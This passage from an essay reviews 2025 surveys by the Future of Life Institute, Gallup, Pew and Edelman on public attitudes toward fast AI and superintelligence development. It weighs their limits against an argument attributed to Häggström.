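No country has held a referendum on whether to accelerate toward a singularity, so surveys are the best available evidence of public opinion. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

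The institute has a stake in the answer, and its 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the machine next year if it were safe. But Gallup found a similar reluctance to hurry in a survey of 3,128 American adults that spring. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question didn't mention superintelligence, so someone could have chosen the first answer while thinking about privacy.

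Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest were equally concerned and excited. The survey did not include China, which might have changed the results. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman that year, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

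The American elections of November 2026 came a little closer to what Häggström asked for, because AI mattered to many voters, but nobody asked them whether to build superintelligence.

These surveys show no majority in favor of haste, at least in the United States. They also don't prove Häggström's reader wrong, because none included a question that weighed a risk of extinction against a much longer life. A fair question would have to state the size of the risk, which experts disagree about.
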